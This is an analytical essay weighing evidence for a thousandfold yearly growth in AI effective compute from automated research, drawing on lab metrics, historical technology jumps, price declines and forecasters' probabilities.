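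Other company figures describe AI's contribution to the work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast less than a year later. Extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research Claude leads, Todd expects Claude to lead most of that research by mid-2027 and the research to be almost fully automated by the end of that year. None of these figures measures how quickly the resulting models improve.

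OpenAI has been more careful about the distinction. In September, it announced an "automated research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026) that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with its measures of code and experiments. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported in November that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs its models. If agents did 46% of a researcher's work unaided and helped with nothing else, the uplift would be only 1/0.54, or 1.9x. A tenfold uplift would have to come mostly from work that people and AI do together.

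### OpenAI's sevenfold faster fall in loss

OpenAI's pretraining losses seem to show a much larger acceleration than AECI does. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 and found that loss fell seven times as fast after a break in February 2026.

The ratio is so high partly because the first line is nearly flat. Loss hardly changed from GPT-4 (about 0.91) to GPT-5.2, while reinforcement learning and longer reasoning kept making the models more capable. Because pretraining had barely improved over that period, a sevenfold acceleration in it is compatible with a much smaller acceleration in capability.

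The scaling law for loss, which has an exponent of −0.1, can be used to roughly convert a change in loss into effective compute for pretraining. From a starting loss of 0.90, the result depends on the irreducible loss, which is unknown.

| Irreducible loss | Yearly growth at the old rate (0.022 a year) | Yearly growth at the new rate (0.156 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.5x | 20x |
| 0.50 | 1.8x | 140x |
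| 0.60 | 2.1x | 1,500x |

So the new rate could correspond to anything from a fairly ordinary year to a more than thousandfold gain. The old rate works out to about 2x a year in every row, far below the usual 10x. Either OpenAI's pretraining stalled for several years, or an exponent measured on small models doesn't apply to this data.

There is good reason to think it stalled. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that the sudden fall mostly matches what was already public. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the methods it had accumulated and use chips it had not previously managed to combine in one large training run. gw estimates that Spud and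 GPT-6.2 are five or six months apart, which is enough time for another large run, since one usually takes three or four months.

From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the recent models at 0.76, loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, an average of 0.043 a year. That is twice the slow rate and little more than a quarter of the fast one. If gw is right, the fast rate should fade once OpenAI has used up its backlog. AI may still have shortened the repairs or the training runs that followed, but on this account the sevenfold ratio is weak evidence that it did.

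There are also doubts about the measurement itself. OpenAI took its test text from its own code and admits there isn't much of it. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though thezvi doubts that it is.

Even a perfect record of pretraining loss would miss much of the progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares reasoning models with public weights and equally good pretraining but different release dates. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best score among all such models, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds at the leading companies, about half of recent progress there came from work that doesn't show up in pretraining loss. Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve too, but companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data, so loss levels can't be compared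 directly between companies.

### A steady index at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, the news site Decrypt reported in October in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more compute and investment.

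By contrast, in an interview a few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's most senior executives, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International covered the interview on 29 November.

Both statements can be true. AI may do a growing part of the work while the index rises no faster than before, if ideas are getting harder to find or the company is adding less of some other input. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing newer models than those in the October report. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and he gave no figure for the speed-up.

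DeepMind's report weakens the case for inferring acceleration from the amount of code that AI writes. AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google, but only Anthropic's index shows a clear acceleration. Kwa's calculation assumes that researchers spend their time where it helps research most. But if the extra code goes mostly into unimportant work, code output can rise eightfold without much effect on the models.

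Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a broader case from data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' real tasks. Naam converts scores on the Epoch index into METR's time horizons and gets 26.7 hours for the best models in September, at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes that Naam finds in OpenAI's internal work, and 177 times the horizon of about 9 minutes in Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

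The gap is too large to ignore, but it doesn't rule out faster progress. Real requests are often vague, some are impossible, and an agent that can't finish a task alone may still save a researcher hours. Performance can also be low and still be improving fast. The data are stronger evidence that benchmark horizons don't measure the length of projects AI could take over, and they make a tenfold labour uplift at OpenAI or Google hard to believe. Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic, which has published none.

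### Differences in measurement and differences in progress

The estimated speed-ups differ (1.9 at Anthropic, seven at OpenAI and none at Google) in large part because they use different measures. AECI includes gains from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not capture. OpenAI's ratio uses an unusually slow period as its baseline, whereas METR compared Anthropic's recent models with a period when reasoning models were already raising scores quickly. Access also affects the estimates, since METR could include internal models that would not appear in a public trend for months.

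Model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also "getting harder to measure", according to the full title of METR's separate November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). When models solve most of a test, only the few remaining tasks can distinguish a good model from a better one. This makes the most recent part of a trend the least certain, and estimates of acceleration depend on that part.

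Some of the differences are probably real. OpenAI had a backlog of pretraining work that its rivals may not have had. Anthropic started from behind, and its best model now scores about the same as OpenAI's on the Epoch index, so part of its faster pace may have been catching up. The all-developer ratio of 1.4 removes some of that catch-up effect, so it is a better estimate than 1.9 for the frontier as a whole, though not for Anthropic.

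The gap between Anthropic and Google is harder to explain, because Google also measured progress with a capability index. If Anthropic's effective compute grew 80x in a year and Google's grew 10x, the eightfold difference is worth about 14 points on AECI. Google may use AI less effectively in its research, or its index may respond differently to the same improvements. Publishing both companies' scores for the same models on the same tests would show which explanation is right.

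## Fast improvement in other technologies and in earlier AI

METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's effective compute were growing by as much as about 1,000x a year. Other technologies have very rarely improved that fast, and only on narrow measures, such as the power of a kilogram of explosive or the cost of solving one kind of puzzle.

### Explosives

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that this rating rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500, a 2,250-fold gain in a single step. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, that gain would have taken about 5,600 years.

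Grace lists several features that may explain the jump. Nuclear fission released a form of energy that physicists had only recently discovered. The United States spent $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) on the project, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. By the time scientists understood that an atomic bomb was possible, it was already worth developing on a huge scale. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, so engineers couldn't start with a tiny bomb and improve it gradually.

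Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness compares human-level AI to the fission bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which multiplied yields another thousandfold seven years later. That increase is equivalent to steady growth of about 2.7x a year, well below the ordinary growth of effective compute.

Aschenbrenner's own example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Fission made a single bomb thousands of times as powerful, but at first it hardly changed how much destruction a whole raid could cause. Earlier in 1945, hundreds of bombers had dropped thousands of tons of conventional bombs on Tokyo, with destructive power similar to that of the one bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

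### Computer chips and DNA sequencing

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so a thousandfold gain takes about 20 years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that sustaining even that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also find that research effort rose while each researcher achieved less in the other industries, products and firms they examined. Clancy reviews their results alongside other studies in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* and broadly agrees, while allowing for exceptions.

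This is the best historical evidence for the premise that ideas get harder to find. But the 18-fold rise in effort is only about four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period of more than four decades. That is about five doublings of density per doubling of effort, or an r of about 5, in line with Davidson's estimates for hardware.

The cost of sequencing DNA has fallen faster than the cost of computing. Figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute show the decline suddenly outpacing Moore's law from January 2008, after sequencing centres switched to machines that read enormous numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which uses the institute's data, sequencing a human genome cost about $3 million that January and about $750,000 later in the year.

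Five years at that rate would have made sequencing 1,000 times cheaper, but the rate didn't last. By 2022 a genome cost about $500, 190,000 times less than two decades earlier. Over the whole period, the cost fell by an average of about 1.8x a year, or 1,000x in roughly 12 years.

### A search for sudden jumps

Grace's figures on explosives come from a project by AI Impacts, a research group that looked for abrupt progress across many technologies. The project measures a jump by how many years earlier the progress arrived than it would have if the previous trend had continued. A "moderate" jump equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and a "large" one at least 100. A jump is "robust" if the researchers judge that it clearly departs from the past trend.

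Across 37 trends, Grace reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps and five that caused moderate, robust ones. Another 48 events put progress at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, but that trend was too unclear for the jump to be remarkable. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* has a slightly different tally, with a large jump of some kind in 15 of 38 trends. These counts give only a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in technology generally, because the project chose trends it thought might contain them (AI Impacts, 2015).

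A jump worth more than a century of progress can still be a small multiple:

| Event | Measure | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 m | 62.5 m | 5x |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | 1 mile | 25 miles | 25x |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | ship | aeroplane | 4x |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power relative to TNT | 2 | 4,500 | 2,250x |
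| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time from Moscow to New York | 14 hours | 24 minutes | 35x |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | about 30 K | over 90 K | 3x |

Of the ten large, robust jumps, only nuclear weapons clearly exceeded 1,000x. But if effective compute normally grows 10x a year, a year of 1,000x growth would put AI only two years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years, so it would not include this one. Even Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in a year would be a borderline case. The rarity of large jumps is therefore weak evidence against the thousandfold claim, since such growth would be a modest departure from a trend that is already extremely steep.

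One of the ten cases shows why steep trends are risky to extrapolate. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But British warships, which Grace uses as a stand-in for large ships in general, had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ships then stopped following the curve, and on many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. AI progress could likewise stop following an accelerating curve, even one that fits past progress well.

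The flight and missile cases are more encouraging for forecasters. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were already much faster than ships. Grace thinks people could have predicted the missile jump in the same way, by noticing that rockets were improving faster than planes. Full research automation might involve a similar threshold, with AI improving for years at tasks that still need some human involvement.

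### Algorithms and self-play

A new algorithm can improve performance overnight, because it runs on existing machines. Suppose one method of sorting a list of n items takes n² steps and a better one takes n × log₂ n. The better method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million. So one discovery can bring a thousandfold gain on a large enough problem, but most progress is much slower. At 28% a year, the rate Eth and Davidson cite for the median class of algorithm, a thousandfold gain takes 28 years.

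Self-play has produced some of the fastest learning in AI. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random moves and trained without human games. It played against itself, adjusted its neural network to favour the moves that led to wins, and then played against the improved version. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook one of the strongest chess programs after four hours of training on thousands of chips. Aschenbrenner cites the earlier AlphaGo, which learned from human games before playing against itself and quickly became superhuman.

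AlphaZero's improvement has no meaningful multiple, because it started with no skill. It improved through a feedback loop in which a better player produced better games to learn from. The loop worked because a computer can apply the rules of chess to score any finished game exactly, with almost no computation. People had designed the learning method, and AlphaZero never changed it. AlphaZero is good evidence that AI can pass human level quickly when a computer can score every attempt, but much weaker evidence that AI can find better ways to train AI.

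### The price of a fixed level of performance

Some of the largest yearly improvements in AI have been in price. Epoch AI measured the decline by choosing a level of performance, finding the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and fitting a line to the prices. One such level is GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12, about 300 times less. The fitted line for this level falls 40x a year, and the median across all levels and six benchmarks is 50x. At 50x a year, prices take about 21 months to fall a thousandfold.

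The top figure, 900x a year, is close to the thousandfold claim. It measures the fall in the price of matching GPT-4o on the same science questions, and it comes from a line fitted to only four prices. Those prices fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, a drop of about 60x, which would reach 900x in a year only if they kept falling at the same rate for another five months. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest drops are recent and may not persist.

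In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found much slower declines of 5x to 10x a year. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark rather than the price per token, because reasoning models use far more tokens to answer a question. They also used almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI did, and covered a later period, from April 2024 to late 2025. The different measure probably explains less of the gap than the larger sample and later period do, since Epoch AI left out reasoning models and found that evaluation costs fell about as fast as token prices. The lower estimate is the better guide to the later period because it is based on so many more models.

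Much of the price decline has causes other than better algorithms. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which any company can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the remaining decline was about 3x a year. The rate also depends on the level of performance. Prices fell 31x a year for the highest band of scores on the science questions and only 1.7x for the lowest.

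Prices for a fixed level of performance also measure progress in matching older models, not in surpassing them. Matching an old model got cheaper, but the cost of running benchmarks on current models stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices overall fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly 3x a year.

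### From $4,560 to two cents per puzzle

The largest fall in cost is on ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 became the first model to do well on the original version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 87.5% of the puzzles with 1,024 attempts at each, at $4,560 per puzzle, and 75.7% with six attempts at each, at $26 per puzzle.

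A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 90.5% at about $12. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, calculate that the cost fell 390-fold in one year, but attribute most of the drop to running fewer attempts in parallel. In July 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reached 89.0% at two cents, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*.

| Starting point, December 2024 | End point | Fall in cost | Yearly rate |
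|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 1,024 attempts | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 390x | 390x |
| o3, 1,024 attempts | DeepSeek V4 Flash, July 2026 | about 230,000x | about 2,000x |
| o3, six attempts | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | about 50x | about 80x |
| o3, six attempts | DeepSeek V4 Flash, July 2026 | about 1,300x | about 85x |

The second row's rate averages well above 1,000x a year over 19 months. But running o3 with six attempts instead of 1,024 would have cut the cost 175-fold on the first day, while lowering the score by 12 percentage points. Measured from that cheaper run, the rate drops to about 85x a year, even though DeepSeek's model scores 13 points higher than that run did.

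The starting cost is also an estimate. ARC Prize tested a different version of o3 from the one OpenAI later released, so it had to estimate the cost from another model's price, and it has since changed which model it uses. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), an online analysis that also gives Gemini's figures, puts the cheaper run at $200 per puzzle rather than $26. That would make the falls in cost in the last two rows nearly eight times as large. Developers have also had time to train models for this kind of puzzle, so some of the saving may not extend to other work.

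On the newer versions of ARC-AGI, the main change has been in the scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% to 91% in a year. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. The best system scored about 13% on its 2025 preview. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a run that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Because these scores can't exceed 100%, they can't rise a thousandfold from such starting points, however much the models improve.

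### Mathematics

AI has improved at mathematics as dramatically as any case here, though nobody can express the gain as a single factor. Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That December, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 40.3% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 14.6% of those in the hardest tier. About ten months later, an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours.

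At the ordinary rate of 10x a year, effective compute grows only a hundredfold in two years. A field can therefore change completely without effective compute growing a thousandfold in a year, which supports the view that automated research will have large effects. It also means that spectacular results in one field don't show that such growth has happened.

Patel attributes the mathematical results to great persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and thinks AI research rewards the same combination. As an example, he gives the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. Researchers already knew about attention, the Transformer's core mechanism, and some had seen that it could make training more parallel.

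The example is plausible but easy to find in hindsight, since attention was only one of many promising ideas in 2015. Checking a proof takes little computing power, whereas testing a new training method may require thousands of chips. Progress in mathematics could therefore follow the supply of AI labour much more closely than progress in AI research would.

### Research labour in the historical cases

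A technology can improve a thousandfold on one measure without becoming more useful for most purposes. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, when the fastest ships took more than a week to cross. But a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Similarly, a company can't hand a research project to AI just because AI can solve coloured-grid puzzles for two cents each.

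The nuclear analogy is weak for a different reason. Fission drew on a new source of energy, and faster work on TNT could not have produced a 2,250-fold gain. Forecasts that AI capabilities will grow 1,000-fold in a year are mostly based on the assumption that automated researchers would make the usual kinds of improvement much faster, without any comparable discovery. Such a discovery could still happen, but the history of explosives is little help in estimating how likely it is.

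The historical cases also lack the main feature of an intelligence explosion, which is research labour that grows as the product improves. People designed the improved bombs and sequencing machines. AlphaZero produced its own training data, but people did the research. In mathematics, AI now supplies much of the labour, but proving a theorem about fluids does not improve the AI's mathematical ability.

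Progress under Moore's law was slow partly because people did the research, and their number grew only 18-fold. If the workforce designing chips had doubled whenever chip density did, the growth model implies that, with r at 5 and a first doubling of two years, ten doublings would have taken less than five years instead of 20. The tenth would have taken about five days. The lack of a precedent is therefore less damaging to the thousandfold claim.

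The same calculation is a reason to treat the model with caution, because nobody could design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in five days, however many engineers they had. Software research has delays too, such as training runs. Proponents can't point to any historical case in which this kind of feedback produced a thousandfold gain.

Aschenbrenner accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that automation would overwhelm this effect, at least for a while, by raising a company's research effort about a millionfold. That is far more than the growth that has kept past progress steady, and he calls it "bizarre" to assume it would be just enough to maintain the current pace. Bloom and colleagues' figures support him, since an 18-fold increase in research effort was enough to keep chips improving at a steady rate for more than four decades.

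Their figures do not show what happens when labour grows but experimental equipment does not. James Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, offers a more relevant comparison. He asks why, if extra research effort speeds up AI so much, tens of thousands of academic AI researchers contribute so little to progress at the leading companies. One likely reason is that academics can't see the companies' unpublished methods, which automated researchers inside a company could. Another is that academics have few chips, as would each automated researcher in a workforce a million times larger.

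## In what sense 1,000x is conservative

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls it "conservative if anything" to assume that a millionfold rise in research effort would make algorithmic progress only ten times as fast. In METR's simpler model, this corresponds to an exponent on labour of one sixth, since 1,000,000^(1/6) is 10. METR's range for that exponent, about 0.1 to 0.35, gives speed-ups from 4x to 126x for the same increase in effort, so ten is a cautious choice. It would still be far too high if σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, were 0.5, because research could then never go more than twice as fast.

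A cautious estimate at one step does not make the whole forecast cautious, because Aschenbrenner's calculation starts with the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers already at work.

### What "conservative" can mean

A forecast is ordinarily called conservative if reality will probably exceed it. Davidson and Houlden's simulation can be used to check this for the year after full research automation. Their initial speed-ups range from 2x to 32x, and about 42% are above 10x, so the probability of a decade of algorithmic progress in that year is roughly 40%. They put the probability of a thousandfold gain at about 60%.

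A forecast with a 40% chance of failing is a central estimate rather than a conservative one. The same shortcut gives a 90% chance that software progress would speed up by more than about 2.6x. With ordinary growth in compute, a 2.6x speed-up would raise effective compute about 65-fold over the year, which is a much better candidate for a conservative forecast.

Davidson and Houlden's model is also conservative in holding the stock of chips fixed, although companies would keep buying more. Davidson's simplest estimate is that ordinary compute growth would add half a year of progress to the year's total. Software would then have to improve only five times as fast as normal to reach 1,000x, instead of six. About 67% of their initial speed-ups are above five, compared with 60% above six, so leaving out compute growth lowers the result by roughly seven percentage points. But the simulation also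 leaves out any pause to make the new systems safe, which makes the result too high.

Safety engineers use "conservative" differently. Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for nuclear engineers, defines conservatism as "being on the safe side", for example by assuming a higher radiation dose in an accident than the best estimate. Such an assumption is deliberately worse than what engineers expect, so it can be sound even if it is improbable. For a government preparing for dangerous AI, faster progress is usually the worse case because it leaves less time. It might therefore be sensible to prepare for 1,000-fold growth in a year even if the probability were only 10%, which would make it a poor forecast.

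Suppose a company's best estimate is that its models will improve 50-fold next year, with a 20% chance of at least 1,000-fold. Its security team is being conservative if it assumes 1,000x when deciding how well to protect the models from theft. But it would be reckless for the finance department to borrow money that the company can repay only after a 1,000x improvement, because the company would have an 80% chance of defaulting.

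Planning for the worst case has drawbacks too. The Safety Case Forum's guide warns that over-conservatism is common and makes safety cases larger and more expensive. Pessimistic assumptions can also lead analysts to predict the wrong sequence of events, which is partly why many countries have moved towards realistic estimates with stated uncertainties for accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, similarly argues that an AI policy plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

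In *Golden rule of forecasting*, the forecasting researchers Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) call a forecast conservative if it is consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past. By that standard, the conservative forecast for next year is the ordinary 10x, or perhaps 80x if METR's measurement at Anthropic counts as knowledge about the present. A published reply, *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, warns that the term "may lead to misunderstandings". It can do so in the debate over AI, where METR called the assumptions of its simpler model conservative because they make automation slower.

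### From a conditional probability to an overall one

Because Davidson and Houlden's 60% is conditional on full research automation, the overall probability also depends on how likely automation is:

P(1,000x) = P(A) × P(1,000x given A) + P(not A) × P(1,000x given not A)

A stands for full automation by some chosen date. If P(A) is 50%, a number chosen only for illustration, the first term is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. If a thousandfold year had a 5% chance of happening without full automation, the second term would add 2.5 percentage points.

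Allowing for a one-in-five chance of a deliberate slowdown long enough to prevent the gain would lower the 30% to 24%.

The conditional probability is itself uncertain. With initial speed-ups between 2x and 8x, it was about 20%.

| Chance of full automation by the date | Overall chance if the conditional figure is 20% | Overall chance if the conditional figure is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 15% |
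| 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 90% | 18% | 54% |

The table leaves out gains that happen without full automation. On Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, even someone certain that full automation is coming should therefore put the probability of a thousandfold gain in the following year at no more than 60%.

Using the same conditional figure for every date is a simplification, because Eth and Davidson think an explosion is more likely if automation comes soon.

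### What forecasters expect

The survey closest to the thousandfold claim is a pilot that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting events in general. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the beginning of 2018. If ordinary growth is 10x a year, six years of growth is a millionfold increase, and achieving it in two years would require an average of 1,000x a year.

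The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Assuming that AI would beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought such growth more likely than not, which is close to Davidson and Houlden's result. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. These numbers are only suggestive, because the survey had just 18 participants and some of them seem to have read the definitions differently.

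Most forecasts from November 2026 are about what AI will be able to do, so the growth they imply has to be worked out. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development, but their forecast does not require capabilities to grow 1,000-fold in a year. One of their methods extends the recent pace without any further acceleration and reaches that milestone by the end of 2027. Their other methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

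They also see a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. They define this as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. That forecast probably does imply 1,000-fold growth in a year. In November, the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff on every task Epoch tried. Getting from there to beating the top experts in nearly every field within 14 months would probably take at least as much progress as the step from GPT-3.5 to o3, which took about three years.

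The same reasoning applies to a forecast by Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He described systems that would be much better than humans at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling.

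In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind discussed whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely. Erdil said "10-20%", and Patel puts his view at around 20%.

Erdil gave a 10–20% probability to a software intelligence explosion that continues for many orders of magnitude and produces perhaps ten years of progress in six months. At 10x a year, ten years of progress is a ten-billionfold gain. His probability for a single thousandfold year must therefore be at least 10–20%, and it could be considerably higher.

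Kokotajlo considers full research automation only slightly more likely than not in 2027, so the figure of more than 50% also depends on cases where automation arrives later. For example, an 80% chance that automation comes early enough and a 70% chance that a huge acceleration follows would give a 56% chance of both.

People who doubt an explosion can still expect fast progress. Erdil's median date for what Patel calls "full automation" is 2040, but he expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

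Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default expectation. He also reports that Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's date does not require 1,000x growth in a single year, because 80x a year, Anthropic's recent pace on a 10x baseline, compounds to about 500,000x in three years.

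In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that even a superhuman AI researcher might not lead quickly to TED-AI, because collecting data in fields outside AI research could take much longer. This is a good reason to doubt the TED-AI forecast, but it doesn't rule out a thousandfold gain in effective compute.

Larger panels expect much slower change. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system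 exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

| Forecast | Probability or date | Does it imply a thousandfold year? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey: three times the earlier pace for two years before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Yes, on a 10x baseline |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | No |
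| Lifland and colleagues: TED-AI before 2028 | 35–65% | Probably |
| Christiano: superintelligence within a year | about 33% | Probably |
| Kokotajlo: intelligence explosion before 2029 | over 50% | Yes |
| Erdil: intelligence explosion before 2029 | 10–20% | Yes, and far more |
| Mowshowitz: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | somewhat under 50% | No |
| Patel: superintelligence | by 2030 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute: general intelligence | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | No |

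A "no" means only that the forecast could come true without a year of 1,000-fold growth. Someone who expects general intelligence in 2050 could still expect effective compute to grow 1,000-fold in 2049.

### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

AI progress was at first slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. For example, they had predicted that a model would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

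Most other people expected too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18. AI 2027 was among the most accurate forecasts.

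Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind around 2054, but AI did so in less than two years. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

AI has reached, or nearly reached, some levels of performance much sooner than experts forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although that was only five problems out of 15. In the institute's spring survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with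 80% reliability. Before that survey ended, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Specialists who follow AI closely also underestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, below METR's central estimate of 2x at Anthropic. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his forecast for 2026 from slightly slower progress than in 2025 to noticeably faster progress. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that software forecasts from mid-January already felt "much too conservative" the next month.

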